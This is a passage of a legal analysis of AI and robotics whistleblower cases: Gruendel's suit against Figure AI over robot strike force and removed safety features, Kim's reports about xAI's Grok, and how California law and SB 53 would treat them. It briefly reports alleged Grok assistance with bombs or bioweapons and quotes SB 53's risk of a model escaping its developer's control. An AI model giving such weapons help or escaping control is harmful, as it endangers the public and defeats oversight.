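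In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. The force was twenty times the threshold of pain and, he calculated, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The next day he got a raise of $10,000 a year and a note praising his work. He then wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no answer. He told Edelberg that the company had to move staff away from the robots immediately.

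Gruendel also described a malfunction in which a robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee. According to Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), he alleged that staff stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* recounts that he had set up an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses, but some came to him directly instead. In August he learned that Edelberg had removed a safety feature because Edelberg did not like how it looked. Gruendel said Figure also gave up on certifying an emergency stop.

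Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He sued in federal court in Northern California on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

### Why danger to staff is a firmer basis

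DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) lists three claims in Gruendel's lawsuit, which are the same as the first three in Kim's. But the law behind the two men's warnings differs. Kim's lawyers had to search for a statute that a chatbot's bad behavior might violate, whereas legislatures have spent more than a century writing rules about machines that injure workers.

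California's Labor Code requires every employer to provide a safe workplace and forbids employers to let employees be in an unsafe one, even if nobody has been hurt. A state regulation also requires a written injury prevention programme, with procedures for inspecting the workplace, investigating accidents, correcting hazards and training staff. Gruendel's complaint that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting system describes a breach of that regulation almost item by item, and he would not need to have known which regulation applied to claim whistleblower protection.

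So a warning that a robot might hit somebody is a report of a present violation, even though nobody has been hurt yet. The danger from Grok was also in the future, but no rule required xAI to keep it low in the meantime. If a law had required chatbot makers to test for biological risks and fix what they found, Kim's July conversation would have been as well protected as Gruendel's messages.

Labor Code section 6310 separately forbids employers to fire workers for complaining about unsafe conditions. In *Hentzel v. Singer* (1982), a California appeals court allowed a public policy claim by a man who said his employer had fired him for objecting to tobacco smoke at work. Courts could reasonably extend the same protection to a complaint about a machine that can break a colleague's skull, which is a more immediate danger. Gruendel did not bring a claim under section 6310, but his public policy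 claim can draw on the same principle.

Some of his warnings are less secure. He also worried about the families who would one day have these robots at home. Figure had not yet sold them to households, and no regulation set a limit on how hard a household humanoid may hit. A warning about future customers is closer to Kim's position. In practice it may not matter, because the same test results showed a danger to the staff standing next to the robot. (A home robot is at least a physical product, so the federal consumer product law that probably would not have covered Shane Jones's image generator might one day cover an engineer in Gruendel's job.)

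On causation, all of Gruendel's warnings from 4 June onwards fall within the 90 days. Kalil reports that Figure told Gruendel it was firing him because of a "change in business direction", but the company later told CNBC that the reason was poor performance. Both reasons could be true, but Figure will have to explain why it gave only the first at the time. It will also have to explain his raise. According to Gizmodo, the manager who praised him that summer fired him in September. Figure might argue that a manager who had just rewarded Gruendel had nothing against him. Gruendel answers that the raise came before his most forceful written complaints, so his work was good enough until he sent them.

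### The safety plan that investors saw

Gruendel also makes an argument about fraud. He says he presented a safety plan to prospective investors, that it contributed to their decision to invest, and that Edelberg then gutted it. He told the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Few insiders in these years said anything as useful to their own case, because Gruendel had connected a safety problem to a specific statement to investors and to possible fraud before the company fired him.

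Whether it was fraud depends on the dates. A company may change its plans after raising money, and a broken promise is fraud only if the company never intended to keep it. Kalil's summary says Figure scaled the plan back after the funding round closed. Landymore places the cut before the July impact tests and dates the funding round to September. If that order is right, Figure may have taken money from people who were relying on a plan it had already cut, which would be much worse. A round can also close in stages, with different investors signing on different days.

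Section 1102.5(b) does not require Gruendel to settle this. He needed only good grounds to suspect a violation of securities law, and he probably had them once the chief engineer cut a plan that investors had just approved. Sarbanes-Oxley would not have covered him because Figure is private. Dodd-Frank would have required him to go to the SEC before he was fired, and no account of the case mentions that he did.

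The investor theory is good support, but it should come after the refrigerator, which is easier to follow. To accept the investor theory, a jury would have to work out what investors understood and when they paid.

### Where the two cases stand

As of early December 2026, no ruling, motion to force arbitration or countersuit appears to have been reported in either case, but the dockets may contain filings that reporters did not cover.

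Kim's case could end up in arbitration. He has asked for a jury, but his claims are under state law, so a valid arbitration agreement would probably keep them out of court. His complaint mentions an employment contract without describing its terms. In an October 2025 filing in a lawsuit that xAI had brought against it, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a former xAI finance employee had left because he would not tolerate illegal conduct there, and had recently filed a demand for arbitration. That demand suggests that xAI uses arbitration agreements. If Kim's case also goes to arbitration, it may never produce a public ruling on whether a warning about a chatbot can be a protected report.

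### Kim's warnings under SB 53

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three and a half months too late to cover Kim. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. xAI's largest models almost certainly exceed that threshold, but the models in Figure's robots almost certainly do not, so the law would not have covered Gruendel even if it had taken effect earlier.

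SB 53's whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

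That term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Providing information already available elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

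In the table, Kim's reports are dated one or more years later than they were made, in the same calendar months, so that SB 53 applies to all of them. Every entry is an estimate.

| Kim's report | General California law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few resources for safety (December) | Probably not protected | No, since it identifies no specific danger |
| Grok could help make bombs or bioweapons (January) | Probably not protected | Probably not, because he ran research tools and did not assess risks |
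| Grok needs stronger biological tests and refusals (July) | Probably not protected | Possibly, if he had joined the safety team and had evidence of mass harm |
| Grok discriminates by race (August) | Arguably protected | No, since bias is not a catastrophic risk |

SB 53 would have helped Kim most with the warnings that the older law protects least, and his July warning is the best candidate. Once he was on the safety team, collecting data on whether Grok could help develop bioweapons, he would very likely have been a covered employee. If his tests had shown Grok guiding a novice through steps of an anthrax attack that no public source explains, and he had told Ba, SB 53 would have protected him without requiring him to identify a crime by xAI. If the tests had shown Grok repeating textbook material or explaining how to build a pipe bomb, he would again have had to rely on section 842(p).

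It would not have covered his bias report, which is his best-documented warning. Section 98.6 covers whistleblowers by referring to the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5, but the legislature put SB 53's protections in a new chapter. An employee who relied on SB 53 alone might therefore lose the 90-day presumption, unless a court found another way to apply section 98.6.

SB 53's transparency rules could prove more useful than its whistleblower section. They require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they forbid materially false statements about those risks. Because a state statute imposes these duties, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected breach, whether or not assessing risks is part of the job. If Kim had still been running research tools in January 2026, he could have told Ba that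 xAI was skipping tests for biological risks that it had publicly promised to run. That report would have been protected, even if he could not show that anyone was in danger.

These protections apply only within the state. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover AI workers nationwide, was still a proposal in August 2026, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.
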